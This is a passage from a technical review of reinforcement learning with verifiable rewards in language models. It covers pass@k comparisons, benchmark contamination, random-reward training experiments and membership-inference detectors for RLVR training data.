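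Yue and colleagues tried to rule out lucky guesses. They removed 12 AIME 2024 problems that looked easy to guess and read the successful solutions to the hardest of the rest. The base model had sound reasoning for 5 of 6 such problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the RLVR model for 4 of 6. On the hardest GSM8K problems, the base model had sound reasoning for 24 of 25 and the RLVR model for 23 of 25. The base models also caught up on coding problems, where it is hard to write a program that passes a set of tests by luck. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, although the hand-checked samples were small.

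Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reached a different conclusion using CoT-pass@k, a stricter measure that counts an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with an RLVR version of it, using a smaller model to judge the reasoning. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the RLVR model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-pass@k on AIME 2024 and 2025, even at 1,024 attempts.

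The judge may have contributed to the gap, because it counted reasoning as correct only if it was complete. A base model that skipped obvious steps could fail even if it had solved the problem properly. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) found that CoT-Pass@k differs from pass@k on the older Qwen2.5 base model but adds almost no information beyond pass@k on current models.

Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that RLVR favours sound reasoning even though it checks only answers. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, β the chance that flawed reasoning does, and p the share of attempts with sound reasoning. With large groups of rollouts, the average advantage of a sound attempt is

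(1 − p)(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever α is greater than β. Item recall undermines the assumption. If a model remembers that the answer to our problem is 49, even nonsensical reasoning will usually end in 49, so β is nearly as large as α and the reward does little to encourage sound reasoning.

### How the test setup changes the gap

A before-and-after comparison also requires giving both models the same test. Tu and colleagues criticize reports that give the RLVR model many attempts and the base model one or a few. A model with a 30% chance of solving each problem on each attempt scores 30% on pass@1 and 83% on pass@5, so the difference in attempts alone could create a 53-point gap. Limits on answer length also matter. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, raising the token limit changed pass@64 by more than 50 points.

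The prompt can have a large effect on the base model's score. Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.5% on MATH-500 when Yue and colleagues gave it the same prompt as its RLVR-trained versions, with no solved examples. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) chose settings to suit each model and got 64.6% from the same base model in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. Models trained from it with RLVR scored about the same in both papers, at 74.4% and 77.9%. RLVR therefore seems to add about 40 points in the first paper and 13 in the second. The RLVR runs and sampling settings also differed, so the prompt may not explain all of the difference.

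The base model in Yue and colleagues' test still reached 96.2% with 256 attempts. Allowing many attempts is useful here because a model that rarely follows the expected format will eventually do so. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most probable token and got right after RLVR. The base model solved all 29 within 64 random samples, and on average 23.5% of its samples were correct. Better formatting accounted for most of the improvement in short RLVR runs, while longer training added a modest gain in reasoning.

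A model can also raise its score by declining fewer questions. In an invented example, a model answers half of 1,000 questions and gets 20% of those right, for a total score of 10%. If it later answers all 1,000, with the same accuracy on the old half and 10% on the new half, its score rises to 15%, even though it may have gained no knowledge. Tu and colleagues found a large drop in unanswered factual questions. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model left 2,492 questions unanswered, while a version with reinforcement learning for reasoning left only 63. On the questions both models answered, accuracy hardly changed, from 17.4% to 17.1%.

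However, not all of that drop should be attributed to RLVR, because fine-tuning alone can produce almost the same change. A version fine-tuned only to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning left 76 questions unanswered. The result was also better for DeepSeek's own models. DeepSeek-R1 left 81 questions unanswered, compared with 480 for the ordinary model, and accuracy on shared questions rose from 27.5% to 34.6%.

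Scores on small tests are noisy, and on a 30-problem AIME each problem is worth 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran each model ten times on AIME 2024. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. DeepScaleR, an RLVR version of that model, averaged 37.0%, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points. With only one run of each model, the difference between their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 8 points, roughly as large as the 8.3-point improvement. With ten runs each, the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 points, so the improvement is fairly clear.

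Other improvements mostly disappeared when they were re-measured this way. Open-RS3, trained from the same distilled model, had a reported score of 46.7% on AIME 2024. Tu and colleagues measured 30.9%, and Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 29.7%, only a point above the starting model. For the RLVR model that Wen and colleagues studied, however, Tu and colleagues measured a score 1.6 points above the published one.

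### When the gain is better recall

A real improvement after RLVR may still come from what the model remembers. Columbia University's *Helping Language Models Reason to Remember the Knowledge They Already Have* reports a test of GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, without access to any documents. The model recalled 45.2% of the answers when not allowed to reason first and 60.1% when allowed to.

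They then used RLVR on TriviaQA questions, with a reward that depended on the answer and its format. Recall rose to 70.0%, compared with 63.8% after fine-tuning the model on its own correct reasoning. The share of answers that matched the reference exactly rose much more, from 36.5% to 63.6%, but this exaggerates the improvement in memory. The reward gave full credit for an exact match and half credit for a longer response containing the right answer, so training also encouraged brief answers.

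RLVR could have taught the model some answers to the training questions, but it also improved recall on Natural Questions, a different set, from 30.7% to 34.9%. Unless the two sets overlap, RLVR would not have supplied those answers, so the model must already have stored many of them and become better at retrieving them. On SimpleQA, a set of harder factual questions, recall rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, which was not statistically significant. That makes sense if the model had never learned most of those facts.

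The improvement didn't always involve better reasoning. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model considered Rabindranath Tagore, then answered "Abdul Hamid". After RLVR, it answered Rudyard Kipling almost immediately.

Something similar could happen in mathematics if a benchmark was in the training text. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, an RLVR model called Oat-Zero-7B scored 28.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 20.7% for its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On AIME 2025, the scores were 8.8% and 8.7%. The base model could complete the wording of more than half the 2024 problems in the partial-prompt test, and RLVR may have made it better at recalling them. It is also possible that the developers tuned their method on the 2024 exam, or that the 2025 exam was too hard for a model of this size to show any improvement.

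Difficulty doesn't explain every case, because another RLVR model improved on the newer exam. Open Reasoner Zero scored 15.7% on AIME 2025, while its base model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.0% over ten runs. Recall probably doesn't explain the gain, since the exam came out after the base model. A poor prompt for the base model is a more plausible explanation.

### Where the base model's ability came from

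A comparison that starts just before RLVR can't show how the model gained the ability it already had. If the base model solves a problem in 2 of 50 attempts, it might remember the solution, know the method from similar problems, or have practised on written solutions during mid-training. In any of these cases, RLVR could raise its success rate to 45 out of 50.

Wen and colleagues ran into this problem on MATH-500, where Qwen2.5-32B needed only a few attempts to match its RLVR version. They suggest that the questions were either easy for the model or already in its training data, and say it is hard to tell which without knowing what that data was. When Tu and colleagues ran the partial-prompt test on the same base model, giving it only the first 80% of each question, it produced the correct answer for 60.0% of MATH-500 but only 3.3% of AIME 2025. The model had probably seen much of MATH-500,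 so its high pass@k there is weak evidence that it could reason its way to the answers. Even random rewards can raise some Qwen models' scores on MATH-500, which suggests that RLVR does not have to teach them the method.

The starting model may also have benefited from earlier reinforcement learning. ProRL began with the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had learned from worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a model trained with RLVR. When that starting model matches ProRL after thousands of attempts, this shows that ProRL's own training added little to the range of problems the model could solve, but not that pre-training on internet text would have been enough.

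In the two-by-two example, a before-and-after test gives scores only for the two copies trained on text that included the task. To find out how much RLVR would add without that text, researchers have to train another copy and control the data it is trained on before RLVR begins.

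## Training with random or wrong rewards

A before-and-after comparison shows how much a model improved during RLVR, but not whether the rewards caused the improvement. To test this, researchers can repeat the training with the same problems, prompts and algorithm, but assign rewards at random instead of checking the answers. If the model improves almost as much, most of the original improvement didn't depend on rewarding correct answers.

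If two of eight attempts at our remainder problem reach the correct answer, 49, training with correct rewards makes those two more likely. Random rewards are equally likely to raise or lower their probability. They don't automatically help a strong model either, because its rewarded and unrewarded attempts will both be mostly correct.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that random rewards carry no information about correctness. Training with them doesn't depend on the answer key, so replacing the key with a different one would not change the training. The proof assumes that researchers also choose when to stop without looking at the answers. If they report the best checkpoint or the best of several runs, that choice introduces some information about the answers.

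### Large gains in Qwen's mathematics models

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), where Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with several different rewards. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward | What earns a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | The answer the untrained model gave most often in 64 attempts | 27.1 points |
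| Incorrect | A particular wrong answer that the model tends to give | 24.1 points |
| Random | Any response, with a probability of 50% | 21.4 points |
| Format | Any response with an answer inside a LaTeX box | 13.8 points |

Random rewards given with a probability of 70%, 30% or even 0.1% also led to gains of 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. When the probability was zero, the model didn't change, as expected.

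Only the random reward carries no information about the task, so the incorrect reward isn't a pure control. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the incorrect reward still favoured mostly sound reasoning. A response also had to state a readable answer to earn this reward.

The 7.7-point difference between the two runs (29.1 minus 21.4) may greatly understate how much mathematics correct rewards taught the model, because the runs may have improved for different reasons. With correct rewards, the model at first wrote more of its solutions in code, then less as its reasoning in words improved. With random rewards, it kept using more code.

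Random rewards almost never helped the Llama and OLMo 2 models that Shao and colleagues tested. Random and incorrect rewards each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the model, training with anything other than correct rewards changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Either contamination or a harder exam would explain the difference.

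Shao and colleagues argue that accuracy rose because RLVR drew out a useful habit from pre-training. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its responses, although it had no way to run the code. It got 60.9% of those responses right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Random rewards eventually raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%. In the first 150 steps, the model switched from words to code on 142 of the 500 problems, and its accuracy on them rose from 23.9% to 69.0%. This added 64 correct answers, out of an overall gain of 78.

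To test whether code was the cause, the researchers made each response begin with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised the model's score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered the score of the general model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 41.6% to 22.2%, and lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. So writing code helps only models that are already good at it.

Code can't be the whole explanation, though. When the researchers gave no reward to any response containing Python, the format reward stopped helping, but the incorrect reward still raised the MATH-500 score as much as before. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* treats code as one example of a behaviour that training can amplify, and recommends using random and other uninformative rewards as routine controls.

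The model's starting score may also have been too low. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the same team, reports that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points over its default prompt, nearly as much as the 21.4 points it gained from random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who compared the starting scores in several RLVR papers with standardized tests, argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training. Both the base model and the trained model would need retesting with a better prompt, since the trained model might improve too. Still, much of the gain from random rewards probably made up for a bad prompt.

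### Recall as a rival explanation

Wu and colleagues' partial-prompt test had shown that Qwen had learned the wording of many MATH-500 problems, and they thought random rewards were helping it recall the answers. When they repeated the training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B again improved but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not. They also found that Qwen's official chat template substantially lowered the base model's score, and that much of the apparent gain from RLVR only restored the model's score without the template.

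If recall explains the rest, random rewards shouldn't help on problems the model has never seen. Wu and colleagues tested this with RandomCalculation, whose problems a program generates from the whole numbers 0 to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. Each problem combines these in 1 to 20 steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. One of the 5-step problems is

45² − (94/6) / ((76/4)/(19/5) − 35³) + 81²

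The answer is 8586.00036544592. With a pass/fail reward, the model would almost never succeed on problems like this, so the researchers gave partial credit:

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here a is the model's answer, b is the correct one, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The first penalty depends on the absolute error and the second on the relative error. In the example, an answer of 8586 would get a reward of 0.9998, even though it leaves out the middle term. An answer of 8500 would get about 0.495, because it is off by more than 1 but only about 1%.

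Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on 5-step and 10-step problems, using 700 of each for training and 300 for validation. With correct rewards, the model's average reward rose steadily and passed the level it had reached before this training with the best of 16 attempts. With random or incorrect rewards, training was unstable and the model gained little or nothing. Wu and colleagues attribute the small gains, which mostly disappeared on the 10-step problems, to learning the answer format. When they inverted the correct reward, so that only wrong answers earned anything, performance quickly collapsed.

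This is good evidence that correct rewards taught Qwen something about long calculations that random ones didn't. It's weaker evidence that recall explains the gains on MATH-500, because the two sets of problems differ in more than whether Qwen had seen them. A competition problem often becomes much easier with a better approach, such as looking for the repeating cycle in powers of 7. In RandomCalculation, the approach is obvious and the hard part is doing every step accurately. A habit that random rewards can strengthen might help with competition problems but not with RandomCalculation. New competition problems about as hard as those in MATH-500 would have been a better comparison.

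Wu and colleagues also compared the model's responses before and after training, using a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1. After training with random rewards, the overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 but only 0.25 on RandomCalculation. They take this as a sign of recall, but solutions to one kind of problem may vary more in wording than solutions to the other even without recall. Random rewards also preserved more of the original wording than correct rewards did on both sets, including RandomCalculation, which Qwen couldn't have memorized.

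*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) goes further and proposes a circuit inside the network through which such rewards trigger recall.

### How noise could favour likely answers

Random rewards can strengthen recall or a habit of writing code only if their effects add up instead of cancelling out. To explain why they add up, Shao and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both point to clipping, the rule in GRPO that limits how far each update can move a token's probability.

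GRPO compares a token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the rollout. With the usual ε = 0.2 (a different ε from the one in the reward formula), clipping begins when the ratio goes above 1.2 or below 0.8. Above 1.2, a positive advantage no longer raises the token's probability, but a negative one still lowers it. Below 0.8, only positive advantages have an effect. Between the limits, random increases and decreases cancel out on average.

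A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so clipping pushes it back from either side. A token with a probability of 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02. Its probability can never reach the upper limit, so clipping can only push it back up when it falls below 0.68. Over many updates, tokens that start above about 0.83 therefore become more likely, even though the rewards are random.

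According to Wu and colleagues, Qwen's correct answers on MATH-500 consist mostly of high-probability tokens because the model has memorized them, whereas a typical token probability on 10-step RandomCalculation problems is about 0.5. But a good model also assigns high probabilities to routine algebra and Python syntax, so the high probabilities on MATH-500 don't prove memorization and fit Shao and colleagues' explanation just as well.

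Clipping doesn't explain how random rewards would teach a model an unlikely answer format. Wu and colleagues say that the format is the unlikely part of a correct MATH-500 response, and that the model has to learn it before it can retrieve the answers. But under clipping, a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches its upper limit at 0.012. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* describes the result as unlikely behaviours becoming relatively less likely.

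Experiments on clipping have given conflicting results. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, although some runs still improved by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that random rewards could raise or lower a model's reasoning scores considerably. They also tested GRPO on a simple choice problem without a language model. GRPO favoured options that were already likely, while REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, did not.

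In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (December 2025), Chen, Li and colleagues reported nearly the opposite of Shao and colleagues' result. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B several times with random rewards and found that its score often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They also calculated that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That calculation is less convincing than the runs because it ignores direction. With random rewards, the ordinary signal averages about zero, so a much smaller correction that always goes the same way could still matter after hundreds of updates.

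Chen and colleagues think that what clipping mainly does is reduce entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible responses:

H = −Σ π(y|x) log π(y|x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x. Lower entropy should raise the model's accuracy when it samples an answer if its most likely response is usually right, and reduce it if that response is usually wrong. In their runs, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, but scores could improve in either case. When they switched to harder training problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score fluctuated with little lasting improvement. They conclude that lower entropy doesn't reliably improve performance.

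Their alternative explanation is that random rewards do less damage to strong models. If n of G attempts are correct, correct rewards give those attempts a combined advantage of

n(G − n) / G

before any division by the standard deviation. For 2 correct attempts out of 8, this is 1.5, and for 7 out of 8, it is 0.875. With random rewards, the combined advantage averages zero, so the whole amount is lost. A model that is usually right has less to lose, which Chen and colleagues say makes it more likely to improve.

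The formula can explain why random rewards do little harm to a strong model, but not why its score would go up. It also gives the same loss whether 1 or 7 of 8 attempts are correct. Chen and colleagues add that with a strong model, more of the damage comes from failing to reward correct attempts than from rewarding wrong ones, but this doesn't explain a higher score either.

An experiment by Mao and colleagues shows that the number of correct attempts can't be the only factor. They trained two checkpoints of OLMo 2, one from the end of pre-training and one from early in mid-training, on identical responses with identical random rewards. When the later checkpoint wrote the responses, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average over 16 runs and the later one gained 13.7. Since the training data was the same, the difference must come from what the models had already learned.

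Chen and colleagues also found gains outside the Qwen family. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of unclipped training with random rewards, before the training became unstable. The model also improved in a run with clipping. They argue that contamination can't explain these gains, but they also say the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 both showed contamination on MATH-500. To rule out recall, we need gains on problems the model hasn't seen.

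### Gains without signs of memorization

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks that a model could often solve but hadn't memorized. One was the Operation category of KOR-Bench, where the model must apply newly defined mathematical operations. Given part of each problem, neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B completed any of them exactly. KOR-Bench also came out shortly after both models, so they are unlikely to have been trained on it.

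The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on logic puzzles from the SynLogic collection, then tested them on Operation and on other SynLogic puzzles. They trained separate copies on mathematics to test on MATH-500.

| Reward | Qwen, MATH-500 | Qwen, Operation | Qwen, SynLogic | Llama, Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.8% | 27.2% | 1.5% | 60.4% |
| Correct | 71.0% | 82.4% | 42.6% | 76.0% |
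| Random | 57.5% | 53.6% | 10.2% | 69.2% |
| Incorrect | 57.0% | 60.8% | 0.0% | 70.0% |
| Format | 55.3% | 37.2% | 1.5% | 68.8% |

Random rewards nearly doubled Qwen's score on Operation. They also raised Llama's score on that task, but lowered its MATH-500 score from 32.5% to 26.8%. *Mirage or Method?* concludes that random rewards work when the model already has a high pass@k on the task, whether or not it has memorized the problems. In such cases, training elicits an ability the model already has. On SynLogic, where Qwen rarely succeeded before training, correct rewards added 41.1 points and random ones only 8.7.

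The format row shows roughly how much of each gain came from learning to present answers properly. The format reward should teach little else, because once every response follows the format, every advantage is zero and the model stops learning. This reward raised Qwen's score on MATH-500 by 14.5 points, compared with 16.7 from random rewards, and Llama's score on Operation by 8.4 points, compared with 8.8. Format could therefore explain nearly all of both gains from random rewards.

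For Qwen on Operation, the format reward produced only 10.0 points of the 26.4-point gain. On SynLogic it produced no gain, so format can't explain the 41-point gain from correct rewards there. It also doesn't explain the 8.7-point gain from random rewards, but that gain came from a single run and could be luck. The format reward is also an imperfect measure of the effect of format, since it used SynLogic's template, and random rewards might improve other aspects of presentation, such as whether the model finishes an answer without repeating itself.

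Another result in the same paper suggests that Qwen's starting score of 27.2% on Operation was too low. One run trained Qwen on a single puzzle that it never solved, so every reward was zero and the model should have learned nothing. Its entropy and response length hardly changed, yet its reported score on Operation rose 42 points, to 69.2%. The most likely reason is that the researchers tested the base model under less favourable conditions. If so, some or all of the 26.4-point gain from random rewards could have the same cause.

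Mao and colleagues have better evidence that random rewards can help without contamination, because they generated their own arithmetic word problems. They gave random rewards to the OLMo 2 checkpoint from early in mid-training. Its accuracy started at 13.5% and rose by an average of 26.8 points across eight runs. Most of the gain came from four runs that ended between 59.0% and 77.5%.

Mao and colleagues then replaced the training questions with random tokens. In one version, they kept the instruction to solve the maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a line in a certain form. In the best of 32 runs, a later checkpoint trained this way rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, it never scored above 23%. The training questions contained nothing to solve or remember, so the gain must have come from a better general way of responding to the instruction.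 That could be as simple as using the right format more reliably, and Mao and colleagues accept that the mechanism may be superficial.

Contamination therefore isn't necessary for random rewards to work, though it may still have contributed to Qwen's gains on MATH-500.

### What no gain would mean

Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 with random rewards to check for contamination and found no gains in performance. This check could usefully supplement their search for test problems in the post-training data. In that search, they removed a training example if it contained at least half of a test problem's eight-token sequences, a rule that could easily miss a reworded problem. If Olmo 3 had memorized the benchmarks anyway, training with random rewards might have led it to recall the answers, as Wu and colleagues believe happened with Qwen.

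Finding no gain from random rewards is good evidence against contamination only if contaminated models usually do gain. As a made-up example, suppose random rewards raise the scores of 40% of contaminated models and 20% of clean ones. The check would then find no gain in 60% of contaminated models and 80% of clean ones. Someone who initially thought contamination was 50% likely should lower their estimate only to 43%.

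We don't know the real rates, because most of the large gains on public benchmarks come from Qwen models. A more convincing check would include a positive control, in which researchers train a copy of Olmo 3 on the test problems and see whether random rewards then raise its score. Spiesberger and colleagues have already made such copies for MuSR and MBPP but didn't train them with random rewards.

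Training with random rewards also can't detect contamination in data that the model hasn't yet trained on. For example, the reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3's Instruct model included ZebraLogic puzzles. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues think those puzzles probably caused the rise. A random-reward run from the base model would have missed this contamination.

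Mao and colleagues' results make both a gain and the lack of one harder to interpret in the random-reward check. Some of Olmo 3's own mid-training checkpoints gained a lot from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems, so a gain wouldn't have proved contamination. For OLMo 2, the average change at 12 mid-training checkpoints ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and was above 10 points at only three. Even at the best checkpoint, only half of the runs improved greatly, so a single run could have missed the large gain.

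We can learn more about the role of the rewards when random rewards produce no gain. If Olmo 3 improves with correct rewards but not with random ones on the same problems, it probably needed the information in the correct rewards. We can say this without knowing how other model families behave. But that doesn't mean RLVR taught the skill from scratch. At the end of pre-training, OLMo 2 gained only 4.3 points on average from random rewards on Mao and colleagues' arithmetic problems, but 79.5 from correct ones. A much earlier checkpoint, trained on less than 1% as much text, gained only 0.4 points even with correct rewards.

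## Detecting which problems were used in reinforcement learning

Researchers could find the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data only because that data is public. For most models, an outsider would have to estimate from the model's behaviour or internals whether a given problem was in the RLVR data. This is a case of membership inference, the task of estimating whether an example was in a model's training data.

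Researchers usually report the accuracy of such a detector as its AUC (or AUROC), the probability that it scores a training problem above an unseen one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Why likelihood gives little away

Detectors built for pre-training text check whether the model assigns a text unusually high probability. The simplest uses the average loss over the tokens. Another, Min-K%, uses only the least probable tokens, since a memorized passage should contain few tokens with very low probability. Both suit pre-training and fine-tuning, which raise the probability of particular text.

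RLVR has no fixed training text for a tester to score. It makes some of the model's own attempts more probable, and an outsider doesn't know what those attempts were. A tester can score new answers from the finished model instead, but RLVR tends to make a model more confident even on problems it didn't train on. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, tried 13 older detectors, some of them on the model's own answers, and got AUCs of only 0.50 to 0.65.

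Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, compared RLVR with fine-tuning on Qwen2-7B. They chose 128 MATH-500 problems that the model solved in some but not all of 32 attempts. They put 64 of these into a pool of 640 RLVR problems and held out the other 64. The reward depended on the final answer, with a small bonus for putting it in a box. The loss detector had an AUC of 0.91 after two passes of fine-tuning on reference solutions, compared with 0.49 both before training and after two passes of RLVR.

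RLVR made the model less likely to write the reference solutions to the training problems, raising the loss on them by 0.56 nats. But the loss rose by almost exactly as much for the held-out problems, so the detector could not use this change to tell the two sets apart.

The difference showed up in accuracy instead. Before RLVR, the model's accuracy was 0.141 on the 64 training problems and 0.132 on the held-out ones, a gap of 0.009. Afterwards, it was 0.170 on the training problems and 0.088 on the held-out ones, a gap of 0.082. The 95% confidence interval is 0.008 to 0.159, so the true gap could be very small. More than half of the widening came from lower accuracy on the held-out problems. An outsider also couldn't use this gap to tell whether a particular problem was used in training, because it compares the average accuracy of two groups that the researchers had defined in advance.

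Four newer methods test for other traces. The table gives the AUCs reported by each method's own developers. They used different models and problems, so the AUCs don't show which method is best.

| Method | What it looks for | What the tester needs | Reported AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Critique | A model that sticks to one solution when asked for another | Token probabilities | 0.59–0.76 |
| DIBA | Changes in accuracy and token probabilities since before RLVR | Both checkpoints, an answer checker and labelled examples | 0.71–0.84 |
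| Min-kNN Distance | Repeated answers that resemble each other | Sampled answers only | 0.57–0.80 |
| LaRA | Unusual internal responses to missing information and rewording | The model's weights and comparable clean problems | 0.54–0.82 |

### Asking for a different solution

A model that has earned many rewards for one approach to a problem may find it hard to switch to another. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, based Self-Critique on this idea. The test has three steps:

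1. Give the model the problem and let it answer, always taking the most probable next token. At each position, record the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is near zero where the model is almost certain what comes next.
2. Show the model its own answer, ask for a solution that takes a different path, and record the entropies again.
3. Compare the two lists of entropies, E₁ and E₂:

score = cos(E₁, E₂) · min(|E₁|, |E₂|) / max(|E₁|, |E₂|)

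Here |E| is the length of a list, and zeros fill out the shorter one. A high score suggests that the problem was in the RLVR data.

Most solutions to our remainder problem use the repeating cycle of four, but we can also write 7²²² as (50 − 1)¹¹¹. Every term in the expansion is a multiple of 100 except 111 × 50 and −1, which add up to 5,549, so the remainder is 49. When asked for a different solution, a model that hadn't trained on the problem might try this one, while a model that had been rewarded for finding the cycle might find it again.

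The score is a crude measure of whether two solutions are alike. It compares entropies position by position, so one extra sentence near the start of the second answer misaligns everything after it. A problem with only one natural method may also score high even if it wasn't in the training data. Detection fell to about chance when Tao and colleagues asked for an unconventional solution without showing the model its first answer.

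To measure accuracy, they built a benchmark called RL-MIA. They took 15 of the 30 problems from each of AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, and added them to about 46,000 other mathematics problems for reinforcement learning. The detector then had to separate the 15 training problems in each exam from the 15 they had left out. This is a fair comparison because both halves come from the same exam. RL-MIA also covers two kinds of generated logic puzzle, with 50 training puzzles and 50 unseen ones of each kind. One kind is Knights and Knaves, in which the solver works out who is lying.

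Self-Critique had an AUC of 0.72 on each exam with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and averaged 0.70 over the four tasks. It averaged 0.64 with DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct. Perplexity, which is a function of the loss, averaged 0.51 and 0.53 with the two models, respectively. With 15 problems in each group, an AUC of 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.09, so the true value on either exam could be from 0.54 to 0.90.

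Self-Critique did worse when others tested it. In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the same two models on the same logic puzzles and got AUCs of 0.43 to 0.54, compared with 0.63 to 0.67 originally. They cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens, which could have lowered the AUCs because Self-Critique compares two whole solutions. Even so, the method may not reach an AUC of 0.70 on a new model.

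### Comparing the model with its earlier checkpoint

If the developer has released the checkpoint from before RLVR, a tester can look for problems on which the model changed the most. Liu and colleagues' method, Divergence-in-Behavior Auditing (DIBA), samples eight answers to each problem from each checkpoint. It records how often each one is correct and how far the token probabilities have moved. One of its measures of movement is the average over tokens of

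r − log r − 1

where r is the token's probability before RLVR divided by its probability afterwards. This is zero if nothing changed, and about 0.14 if the probability rose from 0.5 to 0.9. A classifier, trained on problems that the tester knows were or weren't in the RLVR data, combines the measurements into one score.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on some of the MATH test problems and held out others. For the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, the AUC was 0.75 overall, 0.53 for problems that both checkpoints always solved, 0.66 for those that neither ever solved, and 0.88 for the rest.

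The poor result on problems the model had already mastered is expected, since a model learns nothing from a problem during RLVR when every rollout succeeds. This is a serious weakness for someone who wants to know whether a developer used their private problem set. It matters much less for explaining a score, since RLVR can't have raised the model's accuracy on problems it already solved every time.

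Early in training, DIBA's AUC was close to chance. It increased as the model's accuracy on the training problems rose further above its accuracy on held-out ones. These runs could make 60 passes over the data, so DIBA seems to detect heavy training on particular problems and would probably miss many that the model had practised only once or twice. Most of its false alarms were easy problems on which the base model already did well and RLVR on other problems improved accuracy further.

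The AUCs in the table also assume that the tester has labelled examples from the same source as the suspected problems. The classifier did much worse when Liu and colleagues trained it on a model produced with one reinforcement learning algorithm and applied it to a model produced with another.

### Measuring how alike repeated answers are

Zhang and colleagues' method needs neither an earlier checkpoint nor token probabilities. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLVR for 200 steps and found that its answers to the same training problem became increasingly similar. For most problems, the answers fell into two to four groups rather than one, and answers within a group shared the same key steps.

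Their detector, Min-kNN Distance, samples 32 answers to a problem and measures the distance between each pair as the number of edits needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. For each answer, it keeps only the distance to the nearest other answer, then averages the 10 smallest of these. A low average suggests that the problem was in the RLVR data. The average will be low even if the answers fall into several groups of similar solutions, as when a model alternates between two fixed solutions.

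The average AUC over eight models was 0.70, but four of the eight comparisons are confounded. These four used publicly released models, and the training problems came from each model's own RLVR data, while the unseen problems came from AIME, MATH-500 and other benchmarks. If the unseen problems were harder, their answers may have varied more for that reason alone. Perplexity, which should be nearly useless here, reached an AUC of 0.72 on two of the released models, so the two sets of problems were probably easy to tell apart for reasons unrelated to training.

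The other four models were trained on the RL-MIA logic puzzles, where the training and unseen puzzles are of the same kind. Perplexity averaged only 0.53 on these, while Min-kNN Distance averaged 0.68. This is better evidence that convergence is a real sign of RLVR exposure.

Rewording the problems hardly affected the detector. On one of the released models, its AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.71. This robustness is an advantage over searching for matching text, which misses rewordings. But it also means the detector can't show whether a developer used a particular problem or a paraphrase of it.

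### Looking at the network's layers

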